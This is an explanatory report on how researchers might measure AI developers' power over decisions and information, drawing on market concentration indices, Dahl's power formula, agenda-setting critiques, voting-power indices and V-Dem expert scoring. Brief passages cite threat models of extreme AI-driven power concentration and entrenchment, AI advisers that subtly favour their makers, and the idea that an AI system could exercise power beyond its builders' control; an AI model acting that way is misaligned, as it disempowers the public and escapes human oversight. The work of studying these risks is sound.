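# Measuring how far AI developers concentrate decision-making power and control of information

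## What counts as concentrated power over decisions and information

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers supply systems that answer questions, draft documents and sort applications for a great many people and offices. Researchers want to know whether these companies are gaining power over other people's decisions and over what the public can learn. Nobody can observe such power directly, so researchers measure it using things they can count or score, such as sales, users, disputes and the content of answers.

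Market share is the easiest of these to count, but it can overstate or understate a company's power. *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the world market for AI assistants and over 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May 2026. Its share had been above 50 per cent in January, users had become more willing to switch assistants, and OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense in February set off a spike in uninstalls. A company has limited power to dictate terms to customers who can leave this easily, although OpenAI began showing adverts in the same months and was reaching 17 per cent of daily users with them by May.

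The opposite case is common further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the inputs AI depends on, that a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such an input is a small part of the finished product's cost, so a higher price barely matters to the final buyer, but losing the input would stop production. An AI developer could be in the same position with a minor product. If a health service had built its record-keeping around one specialised model and had no substitute, the developer's tiny share of AI sales would be a poor measure of its power over that health service.

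### Power, decisions and information

Philosophers separate "power to", roughly the ability to get things done, from "power over", a relation between two parties. Lazar (2024) sets out this distinction in *Automatic Authorities* and says that Alice has power over Bob, minimally, if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She can do this by making his life better or worse, by changing his options, or by changing what he believes and wants. AI systems are already used in all of these ways. A lender's scoring model affects whether someone gets a loan, an image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity's face removes an option, and a search engine affects what people believe about how to vote.

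A slightly fuller definition is better suited to measurement. It defines "power over" as an actor's ability to change what others do, or are disposed to do, in the direction the actor wants. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) takes a definition of this sort from the political scientists Robert Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner. If a chatbot nudges its users towards an opinion that nobody at the company holds or intended to spread, the company has affected those users, perhaps harmfully, but the effect alone doesn't show power in this sense. Showing power also requires separate evidence of what the company wanted.

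Lazar distinguishes three aspects of how much power an actor has: its degree (how large and robust the effect on a person is), its scope (how much of the person's life it covers), and the number of people subject to it. The number of people can matter more than degree or scope. In an evenly divided electorate with first-past-the-post voting, an actor who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one of them but might still decide the election. A study that looked for large effects on individuals would miss this power.

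Decision-making power is the power to settle a question that binds or strongly affects others. It includes the power to veto and the power to keep a question off the agenda. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the classic case for including the agenda. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used the word "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues. Nondecisions are hard to count because a proposal kept off the agenda never reaches a vote. Bachrach and Baratz also warned against treating the instruments of power as power itself. Whether an instrument works depends on what the other party values, so a list of what a company owns can't establish how much power it has.

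Information control is power over what others can learn. An actor can exercise it either by shaping the channels through which people inform themselves or by withholding what it knows. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples of both. Its examples of the first are AI-run persuasion campaigns and AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. The profile notes that an adviser's bias need not be deliberate, since careless training could also produce it. Its example of the second is companies and governments concealing their AI activities, which makes it harder for others to oppose them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power in society, divides the first form further into deciding what passes for fact and influencing how people interpret the facts. A system could influence interpretation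 even while reporting every fact correctly.

The two forms require different evidence. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and examine the answers, but they have no comparable way to study a safety test that a company never disclosed.

Power over decisions and information can sit with developers or deployers. A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and sets its default behaviour, and a deployer uses a model in a product, service or office. A bank that runs loan applications through a licensed model is a deployer, and a company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it is both. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act draws a similar but not identical line. Its "provider" is a body that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that has never trained a model can be a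 provider. Its "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Separating developers from deployers matters for attribution because both can influence the same decision. When the bank's model rejects an applicant, the bank has set the lending policy, but the developer may have fixed how the model interprets the application, and a count of rejections won't separate the two influences.

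### When concentration becomes extreme

Concentration, in the plain sense, is the degree to which few actors hold a total, whether of sales, computing power, attention or decisions. Most concentration is ordinary and some of it is harmless. For the far end of the scale there is a definition by two writers on AI governance, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the term for a scenario with three components:

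1. **Acquisition.** AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (meaning control over facts and knowledge).
2. **Disempowerment.** The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. **Entrenchment.** The result becomes a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

Each component has its own mechanisms, so it needs its own indicators. Acquisition can come from unequal access to the best models, from unequal access to hardware, or from combining AI with another advantage, such as a state's security apparatus. Much of this can be counted. For example, Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

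Disempowerment is harder to count because it means observing what everyone else loses: workers can no longer earn a living from their labour, voters' institutions no longer check the powerful, or readers get all their information through one company's filter. A company could double its computing capacity without any of this happening. Entrenchment is harder still to measure, since it concerns what would happen if people tried to undo the arrangement. Stead and Hobbs suggest that leaders might no longer need the generals, officials or board members who could once have removed them. Workers might lose their bargaining power, a capability lead might reinforce itself, or a society might come to depend on systems for which no alternative remains. Measures of entrenchment would therefore include how hard it is to switch, whether alternatives survive and whether appeals succeed. *The Concentration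 of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers usable criteria for individuals. It finds concentrated power most problematic where people can't understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change provider or obtain a review, and adds that the theoretical presence of another product on the market is not enough.

Other papers separate the components in much the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who seek to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition and states that it does not measure the outcome of concentration.

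Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. This definition complicates measurement because it covers more than power over other people. An actor with a large enough automated workforce could secure many outcomes without changing anybody's behaviour, because it would no longer need anybody's cooperation. Indicators of obedience and persuasion would miss this power, so measures of what companies can do by themselves are still needed.

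The threshold is also a long way off. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, notes that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. It gives three reasons why power might stay distributed: AI capabilities may turn out more limited than expected, competition may keep good models in many hands, and existing institutions may respond in time. A useful measure must be able to produce evidence for that view as well as against it.

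### Indicators, indices and validity

An indicator is a single observable quantity used as a sign of something nobody can observe directly. An index combines several indicators into one score by stated rules. An indicator is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and precision does not make up for a lack of validity. Kim and colleagues, who propose an index of power among groups of AI actors, cite the political scientist David Baldwin's list of common mistakes in measuring power: starting from an incomplete idea of it, reducing it to one number, and equating it with resources such as money.

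The most widely used measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which uses only data on market share. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market (US Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024).

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the 40 per cent firm contributes sixteen times as much as the 10 per cent firm. The index runs from near 0, with many tiny firms, to 10,000, with a single firm. US competition agencies generally regard a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

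The effective number makes an HHI score easier to interpret. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu credits this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman. The four-firm market here has an HHI of 3,000, so its effective number is 10,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.3.

If the two largest firms merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10, the HHI rises to 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, and the effective number falls to about 1.9. The increase in HHI from any merger is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, which here is 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400 points. In a highly concentrated market, the US agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. ProMarket's (2024) guide to the index explains that some authors use shares between 0 and 1 instead of percentages. On that scale, the same market scores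 0.30 before the merger and 0.54 after it.

Two other common measures are the Gini coefficient and the top-four share. The Gini coefficient expresses how unequal the firms' shares are, from 0 when all firms are the same size towards 1 when one firm has nearly everything. In this example it rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The top-four share adds up the shares of the four largest firms, so it stays at 100 per cent throughout the merger because there were never more than four firms. *Using the Herfindahl Index to Measure Concentration* (1982), an article for competition lawyers, criticises the top-four share for ignoring both differences in size among the leaders and the number of firms below them. The Gini coefficient misses concentration when a market has only a few firms of equal size. Two firms with half the market each have a Gini coefficient of 0 but an HHI of 5,000.

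These calculations don't settle what to count. The Sensor Tower shares for AI assistants give an HHI of between 3,000 and 3,100, far above the US line for high concentration. Akimitsu puts the HHI for usage of frontier models, the most advanced models, near 1,150, well below that line. Dividing each assistant's monthly users by its Sensor Tower share gives about 2.4 billion every time, so the shares are evidently fractions of the assistants' combined user counts, which count a person who uses two assistants twice. Neither HHI is wrong, but they measure different things, and neither measures power.

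Whether concentration appears to be rising or falling also depends on the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads of models that anyone can obtain and run, finds that the HHI fell steeply from early 2024 as the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty grew from 20 per cent to more than half. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business ties between companies and finds that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, even as the number of companies grew. Its HHI for ties around AI models is 0.036, an effective number of about 27.6. That figure is not comparable with competition agencies' standards, by which it would look very dispersed. The paper cautions that the HHI normally rests on market strength, which a count of ties does not capture.

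### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single source of data covers acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment together.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Political theory | Which relations between actors to look for | How large any of them is |
| Expert scoring | How informed people judge matters that no statistic covers | Whether the experts know enough about closed organisations |
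| Market shares, computing power, business ties | Who has acquired the means of power | Whether anyone yields to it |
| Disputes | Who prevails when two parties want different things | Questions that never reach an open dispute |
| User numbers, surveys, legal thresholds | How many people a system reaches | Whether it changes what they think or do |
| Audits of outputs | What the channel carries, and whether it leans | What readers make of it |
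| Experiments | Whether answers shift opinions and choices, and by how much | Whether the shift lasts in ordinary life |
| Usage records | Which decisions people hand over to AI systems | Whether the developer steers those decisions |

The table has no separate row for entrenchment. Researchers can detect it only by repeating one of these measures over years, or when somebody tries to leave and can't.

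The table also rests on the assumption that a person or an organisation holds the power. Lazar thinks this may be wrong, because a system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of those who built and deployed it. A measure that attributes every decision to a company would then identify the wrong actor.

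## How political scientists measure power

Political scientists were already arguing in the 1950s about how to measure the power of presidents, senators and city officials. The usual starting point is still Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which begins with the same idea as Lazar's minimal definition, that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers obey, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side road does have power over them, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight on.

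### Dahl's account, step by step

The statement "A has power over B" is too vague to measure, so Dahl breaks it into parts. His main example is the US president's power over the Senate.

- The base is the stock of resources A can exploit. The president can veto bills and hand out government jobs.
- The means are what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising a judgeship.
- The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, such as whether the Senate passes a tax bill.
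- The amount is how far A's action changes the probability of the response.
- The domain is the number of people or organisations subject to A's power. Dahl himself calls them "respondents" and uses "domain" as another word for the base, but later writers, including Bachrach and Baratz, use it for the people affected.

Dahl gives a formula for the amount, which he labels M after *Macht*, the German word for power.

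M = p₁ − p₂

p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response when A does nothing. Dahl's example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

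The same arithmetic works for an AI developer. Suppose 1,000 employers screen job applications with one company's model, and 20 per cent of them would choose on their own to reject applicants with a two-year gap in employment. The developer then makes rejection the default setting, and 70 per cent of the employers reject such applicants. M is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which means about 500 employers changed their practice. The calculation doesn't use the developer's market share. The result covers one narrow scope and doesn't measure the developer's power over other matters, such as what those employers pay.

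M can also be negative. In Dahl's example, a son who would otherwise have stayed at home on Saturday goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. An AI company would likewise have negative power over a vote if its support for a bill made legislators less likely to pass it.

p₂ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the same employers would have done in the same month without the new default. If the developer introduces the default in stages, researchers can compare employers who have it with employers still waiting for it. The comparison is fair only if the developer didn't choose the first group for reasons that also affect how those employers treat applicants.

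Dahl adds two conditions that rule out a good deal of bad evidence. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. He imagines a corporation whose president announces new policies that the top officials immediately follow, but every policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. Similarly, a government might announce an AI standard that a developer had drafted, and a researcher who looked only at the announcement would credit the government with the developer's power.

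Dahl and two colleagues tried to apply the formula to 34 US senators who served from 1946 to 1954. They wanted to compare what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. No systematic record of this work existed, so they used the senators' votes instead. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it would rank at the top, although the Senate would actually have power over him. An AI company could similarly achieve a perfect record by endorsing only bills that were about to pass. Its success rate would be weak evidence of its power without evidence of what it had asked for earlier and how the bills would have fared without it.

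Dahl says explicitly that M does not depend on A's intent, so M counts accidental effects, which the definition in Kim and colleagues' index leaves out. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl later added A's preferences to his definition, in 1976. Baldwin thinks the word "get" in the original definition already implied purpose, but that is hard to reconcile with what Dahl wrote about M.

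Two actors can have the same M and still differ in power. The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that an adequate measure must include both the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing, which determines how strong B's incentive to comply is. Suppose that two developers each persuade half their customers to let them train models on company documents, so both have the same M. One has to offer a discount worth $10 million. The other only has to announce the new terms, because its customers would need six months to move their records elsewhere. The second developer spends less to use its power, and its customers find it harder to refuse. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, adds the cost to B of complying, since some theorists think it takes more power to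 get somebody to do something costly. Researchers can estimate many of these costs from discounts, lobbying budgets, exit fees and the time a customer needs to switch.

### Asking, listing and watching

Few researchers have had the data for Dahl's formula. Researchers who studied American communities in the mid-twentieth century used simpler methods, which tended to produce different answers from one another.

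The sociologist Floyd Hunter measured power by reputation. In his study of Atlanta, he asked leading residents to choose, from a list of forty names, the ten leaders they would want for a project that needed broad acceptance. Their choices suggested a pyramid, with a few people making the key decisions and a larger group carrying them out. Dahl objected that the question lumped all decisions together. If Hunter had asked separately about taxes, schools and attracting industry, his respondents might have named different people each time. A survey that asked officials to name the most powerful AI companies would have the same flaw unless it specified the decision. It would also measure beliefs about power, which can be outdated or influenced by headlines. Expert scoring, which the V-Dem project uses to rate democracy in different countries, also relies on asking people for their judgments,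 but in a more elaborate way.

C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, identified the powerful by their positions. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that the United States was run by a small elite who held the top posts in business, government and the armed forces. An observer applying his method to AI developers would list their directors and senior executives, note which of them also advised governments or sat on suppliers' boards, and check whether the same names recurred. Such a list is easy to compile again each year. It shows who has the opportunity to exercise power, but a person can hold the top post without exercising power, as Dahl's imaginary corporation president did.

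Dahl preferred to study decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he examined three areas of decision-making in New Haven, Connecticut: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates. As Baldwin describes the method, Dahl judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals. These were different people in each area, so he concluded that power in the city was dispersed, a view known as pluralism. A researcher applying the method to AI would list contested decisions, such as a procurement rule, a data-centre permit and a safety law, and record who proposed what, who opposed it and who prevailed. The list could also include disputes inside AI companies.

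Evidence from decisions is much better than reputation or job titles, but it has its own bias. Bachrach and Baratz point out that if researchers look only at decisions, and credit everyone who takes part with some power, they will find power widely spread wherever they look. By this reasoning, even nonvoters have power, because they, like voters, in a sense affect a close election.

### Power that leaves no visible dispute

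Bachrach and Baratz criticized the New Haven study mainly for missing nondecisions, the issues kept off the agenda. To find out whether AI developers keep issues off the agenda, a researcher could compare early and late drafts of a law, ask officials which proposals they dropped, or compare similar places. Suppose several states debate a rule on AI in hiring, but the state where a large developer has its headquarters never does. That difference alone would prove little, because the state's voters might not care about the subject. The researcher would also need to find someone who wanted the rule and show how the developer, or fear of the developer, stopped it.

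Fear of the developer might be enough to change what others do, because people often adjust to what they expect a powerful actor to do. Bachrach and Baratz call this "the rule of anticipated reactions", a term they take from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. Their example is a president who sends Congress only those bills that most members already like. He gets everything he asks for, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, if a regulator proposes only what the AI companies will accept, every proposal may become law without the companies needing to object, and a count of victories will make the regulator look strong. Dahl's 1957 formula handles such a case badly, because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does nothing, and here the companies are A and do nothing. The 1976 definition allows researchers to ask how B's behaviour varies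 with what A wants, whether or not A acts, and Baldwin says this was its main attraction.

Bachrach and Baratz also thought that compliance alone was poor evidence of power. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed. They call this "authority", because the soldier finds the order reasonable by his own values. They reserve "power" for compliance out of fear of a penalty, "influence" for compliance without a threat or reasoned agreement, and "manipulation" for cases where the person doesn't realise that anyone is making a demand. Dahl's formula can capture at least part of this distinction if the researcher specifies the means. The order has a high M because it changed the soldier's behaviour, while the gun has an M of zero because he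 would have halted without it.

The reason people comply with an AI developer affects what a measure of their compliance means. A hospital might adopt a developer's recommended settings because its doctors have checked them and agree, because the contract penalises any other choice, or because nobody noticed that there was a choice. Counting the hospitals that use the settings would not distinguish these reasons. Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that telling such reasons apart requires mind-reading. They answered that courts infer intent from behaviour, and that researchers can do the same by observing the situation in detail.

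Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, took the criticism further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that A can influence what B wants and thinks, so that B never objects. Neither Dahl's search for defeated proposals nor Bachrach and Baratz's search for suppressed complaints would detect this. A researcher following Lukes would look for changes in what people want that suit a developer. For instance, if a developer profits from storing private conversations, the researcher could ask people how they feel about such storage before they start using its chatbot and again a year later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who never used it.

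It is much harder to establish that people have come to want something against their own interests. Baldwin discusses Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, which Lukes relied on. Lukes treated steelworkers who put up with poisonous air as acting against their interests, but he assumed they could have cleaner air without losing their jobs. If their jobs might have been at risk, their silence could have been a reasonable choice. A chatbot user who gives up privacy for a useful service is in a similar position. In the book's second edition (2005), Lukes conceded that people have many conflicting interests and that power need not harm those subject to it. His examples of power that can benefit people included seat belts, teaching and parenting.

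Baldwin defends Dahl on the larger question, arguing that the critics mistook the method of the New Haven study for Dahl's concept of power. In Dahl's abstract definition, B's response can be anything, including a legislator's failure to introduce a bill or a user's change of opinion. Lukes himself has admitted that Dahl's 1957 concept covers agenda control and the shaping of preferences, although he denies that this was the concept behind *Who Governs?*. Baldwin also notes that the book discusses non-issues and dominant beliefs, and that its critics concentrated on one of its six working definitions of influence. Dahl had calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, so the usual label for his view, "one-dimensional", is strange.

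Baldwin seems right about the concept, but the critics' point about method still holds. Even if a definition of power covers suppressed proposals, a researcher who has data only on proposals that came to a vote can't use it to find them. The pluralists' demand for evidence also still applies. Agenda control is only a suspicion until a researcher can connect the developer to the missing proposal and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

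### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

Formal votes are the easiest decisions to study because everybody knows the rules, but a voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power over the result. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting how often each voter is decisive. Lionel Penrose devised the index in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to the textbook chapter *Calculating Power*. In the method the chapter describes, the researcher lists every coalition with enough votes to win, marks each member whose departure would make that coalition lose, and divides each voter's marks by the total number of marks.

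Take a company with three shareholders, who hold 50, 49 and 1 of its 100 votes. A motion needs 51 votes to pass.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

The shareholder with 50 votes is decisive three times and the others once each, so their index values are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The shareholder with 49 votes has no more voting power than the shareholder with one, because each can win only by joining the largest shareholder. Together they have 50 votes, one too few to win.

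Moving a single vote can change how power is distributed. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes. If the middle shareholder sells one vote to the largest, the votes become 51, 48 and 1, and the largest holder wins every time. If the largest holder instead sells one vote to the smallest, the votes become 49, 49 and 2. The Mathematics Democracy Institute uses this second split to show that a party with 2 per cent of the seats can be as powerful as each of the two large ones, since any two of the three can pass a motion.

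| Votes | Banzhaf index | HHI of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 48, 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 4,906 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 4,902 |
| 49, 49, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4,806 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index changes little across the three cases, even though voting power shifts from one person's complete control to perfect equality. A researcher who used the index to track the concentration of votes at an AI developer could therefore miss one person gaining control.

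This matters at companies that give their founders shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 14 per cent of an AI developer's shares, and each of these shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. For every 100 shares, the founder has 140 votes and everyone else has 86. The founder therefore casts about 62 per cent of the votes and has all the voting power on any motion that needs a simple majority, while an investor who owned 40 per cent of the company would have none. A founder could keep control with only a little over 9 per cent of the shares, because 9.1 of every 100 shares would carry 91 votes and the rest would carry 90.9.

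The result also depends on the majority required. If changing the company's charter required two-thirds of the votes, the same founder could block a change but not pass one. Nine directors with one vote each have equal Banzhaf scores, but those scores mean little if the founder has enough shares to remove any director who votes against the founder's wishes. The Mathematics Democracy Institute notes that some arrangements, such as the US legislative system, can't be written as a single weighted vote. The same might well be true of a developer whose founder, board and controlling charity each had separate rights. A researcher would then have to work out who could pass or block each type of decision.

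The choice of index also matters. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* compares it with the better-known Shapley-Shubik index, which counts how often each voter turns a coalition into a winning one, across all the orders in which voters could join. With votes of 50, 49 and 1, Shapley-Shubik gives the largest holder two-thirds of the power, while Banzhaf gives three-fifths. The paper also finds striking differences between the indices as the number of small voters grows towards infinity, roughly the situation of a listed company with a few large shareholders and very many small ones.

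Both indices describe what the rules make possible. The Banzhaf index counts every winning coalition equally, although some may never form. If the holder of one vote is the largest holder's daughter and always votes with him, the 49-vote holder will never decide anything, regardless of that holder's index score. One published critique is titled *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. That is too harsh for the founder with 62 per cent of the votes, who controls a simple majority however anyone else behaves, but it is a fair warning about companies where nobody has a majority. Even a correct index shows only who controls the developer, not how much power the developer has over anybody else.

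### Resources and total scores

Much of the available data on AI developers concerns their resources, including chips, money, staff and users. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), explains why lists of resources are a poor guide to power. He was writing about states, and in particular about why the United States, with its enormous arsenal, could lose to a much weaker opponent in Vietnam. He prefers the explanation that the strong player "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker" to the explanation that it played good cards badly. Resources that are useful for one purpose may be useless or even harmful for another. Nuclear weapons, for example, can deter an attack, but threatening voters with them would make a candidate for mayor of New Haven lose the election.

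The same objection applies to an AI developer's computing capacity. That capacity matters a great deal to a smaller company that needs to rent chips, but it may be irrelevant to a court deciding a copyright case, and it could count against the developer when a competition authority decides whom to investigate. Stead and Hobbs's figure for the computing capacity of Amazon, Microsoft and Google is therefore evidence of a base, in Dahl's sense, and whether that base gives the companies power depends on whom they are trying to influence and what they want them to do.

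Counts of resources might predict power slightly better for AI companies than counts of tanks did for governments. Baldwin accepts that money, time and information are useful in more situations than most political resources, and large developers have plenty of money and information. A general-purpose model can also serve hospitals, banks and ministries at once. Researchers would still have to test whether resource counts predict what those organisations do.

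Baldwin also warns against total scores, arguing in *Power and International Relations* that politics has no equivalent of money and so no common unit for adding up power over different people and different questions. Dahl had made the point with an example from his own university. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought there was no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power.

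When researchers combine M across scopes into one score, the ranking of developers can depend on how much someone thinks each scope matters. Suppose that developer A has an M of 0.6 over hospitals' purchases and 0.1 over legislators' votes, and that developer B has 0.2 and 0.4. If both scopes count equally, A averages 0.35 and B 0.30. If legislation counts double, A falls to 0.27 and B rises to 0.33, which reverses the ranking without any change in what either company can do.

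Baldwin still thinks researchers could do much useful work on the distribution of power if they stopped looking for a universal score and measured power within specified scopes and domains. He has some praise for the Correlates of War Project's well-known index of national power, because researchers developed it for military questions and have mostly used it for them. He also accepts that resources can serve as evidence of power, since countries with large economies are likely to influence more people on more issues, other things being equal.

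One practical objection is that this approach could require an endless number of separate measures. Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose work on international politics Baldwin draws on, conceded that there would be millions of possible combinations. They argued that most are too remote to matter, and that researchers can concentrate on the few that are likely and important. A study of AI developers might separately measure their power over hospital purchasing, hiring decisions, safety legislation and the news that people read.

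Some companies can also be compared without a common unit. If company A has more power than company B over every group and every question in the study, A ranks higher whatever positive weights are used. Comparing one company with itself over time is easier because the scope and the people stay the same. If a developer's M over the same hospitals' purchases rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in three years, its power over those purchases would have grown, even if its share of the AI market had fallen.

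## Expert scoring of countries and AI developers

Researchers can ask people who know a country or company well to judge things for which nobody publishes a figure, such as how far a parliament restrains a president or how readily a regulator defers to an AI company, and combine their answers into a score. The most developed project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It scores countries, not companies, but since it began collecting data in 2012 it has had to deal with most of the problems that anyone scoring AI developers would face. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the tenth edition, draws on a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 and involves more than 4,200 experts.

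### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

Around five experts independently answer each question for each country and year. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about freedom from political killings. Experts choose one of five answers, from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically, usually with its leaders' approval) to 4 (there are no such killings). The three answers in between are that the authorities respect this freedom "weakly", "somewhat" or "mostly", and two experts with the same information may choose different ones.

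A simple average of the answers would treat every expert's "mostly" as the same amount of freedom. V-Dem instead assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. Each expert perceives that position with some error, then converts the perception into one of the five answers using personal cut-off points. The probability that an expert gives answer k is:

Pr(k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

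Here z is the country's true position, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's cut-offs on either side of answer k, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the cumulative normal curve, which converts distances into probabilities.

Suppose a country's true position is 0.8 and two experts, Anna and Bruno, both have typical errors of 0.5. Anna answers "mostly" or higher whenever she perceives a value above 0.5, while Bruno does so only above 1.0. Anna will then answer "mostly" or higher about 73 per cent of the time and Bruno about 34 per cent, even though their perceptions of the country are the same on average. The V-Dem model estimates each expert's cut-offs and error size together with the countries' positions, so it can attribute part of the disagreement to Bruno's stricter standards. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers bear little relation to the estimated positions.

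This works only if experts have rated some of the same cases. If every expert on one country were as strict as Bruno and had never rated another country, nobody could tell whether the scores reflected strict experts or a repressive government. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country. Some 600 experts, about 12 per cent of the total, have done so, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). V-Dem also uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries that any expert can rate without special knowledge. The same technique would suit AI companies. A researcher could ask every expert to rate an imaginary developer that publishes its safety tests but lets no outsider repeat them, and then compare the ratings to see how strict each expert is.

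V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty with each score. To keep that range from being too narrow, its model counts the whole period as one observation when none of a country's experts changes an answer for decades. Otherwise, fifty identical answers about a stable northern European country would count as fifty separate confirmations that the experts were reliable. The model's scores are still more precise than simple averages. Pemstein and colleagues show that averaging the raw answers about political killings in the Netherlands gave ranges so wide that the one for the Nazi occupation overlapped with those for every other period, while the model placed the occupation clearly below the rest.

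As a rule of thumb, V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as more than measurement error when their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Overlapping ranges are a good reason to ignore small movements in a ranking, although a real change may still have occurred.

Good statistics can't make up for a badly chosen panel, and V-Dem has strict rules for recruiting experts. At least three of the five experts should normally be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem rejects people with close ties to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. It also keeps its experts' names secret, because repressive governments might punish them and other governments might try to influence the ratings. The rule about close ties would be hard to apply to a panel on AI developers, because many of the people who know most about a company's models work there, used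 to work there or depend on it for research access.

### Checks on leaders and control of the media

*V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) includes indices of judicial and legislative constraints on the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the cabinet. The judicial index covers whether the executive obeys the constitution and the courts, and whether judges can act independently. The legislative index covers whether parliament and bodies such as the ombudsman can question and investigate the executive. An analyst could ask similar questions about an AI company, such as whether its chief executive complies with the board's decisions, whether the board can obtain internal documents, and whether anyone has ever stopped a product launch.

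The codebook covers information with an index of freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. A partner survey, the Digital Society Project, covers the internet. Its *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) has one question on a government's capacity to filter the internet and another on how much filtering it does in practice, with a similar pair on shutting the internet down. Other questions cover the monitoring and censorship of social media. The distinction between capacity and practice is worth copying for AI. Any company that runs a chatbot has the capacity to suppress a topic, so a score for capacity alone would be high for all of them and would not show which ones had used it.

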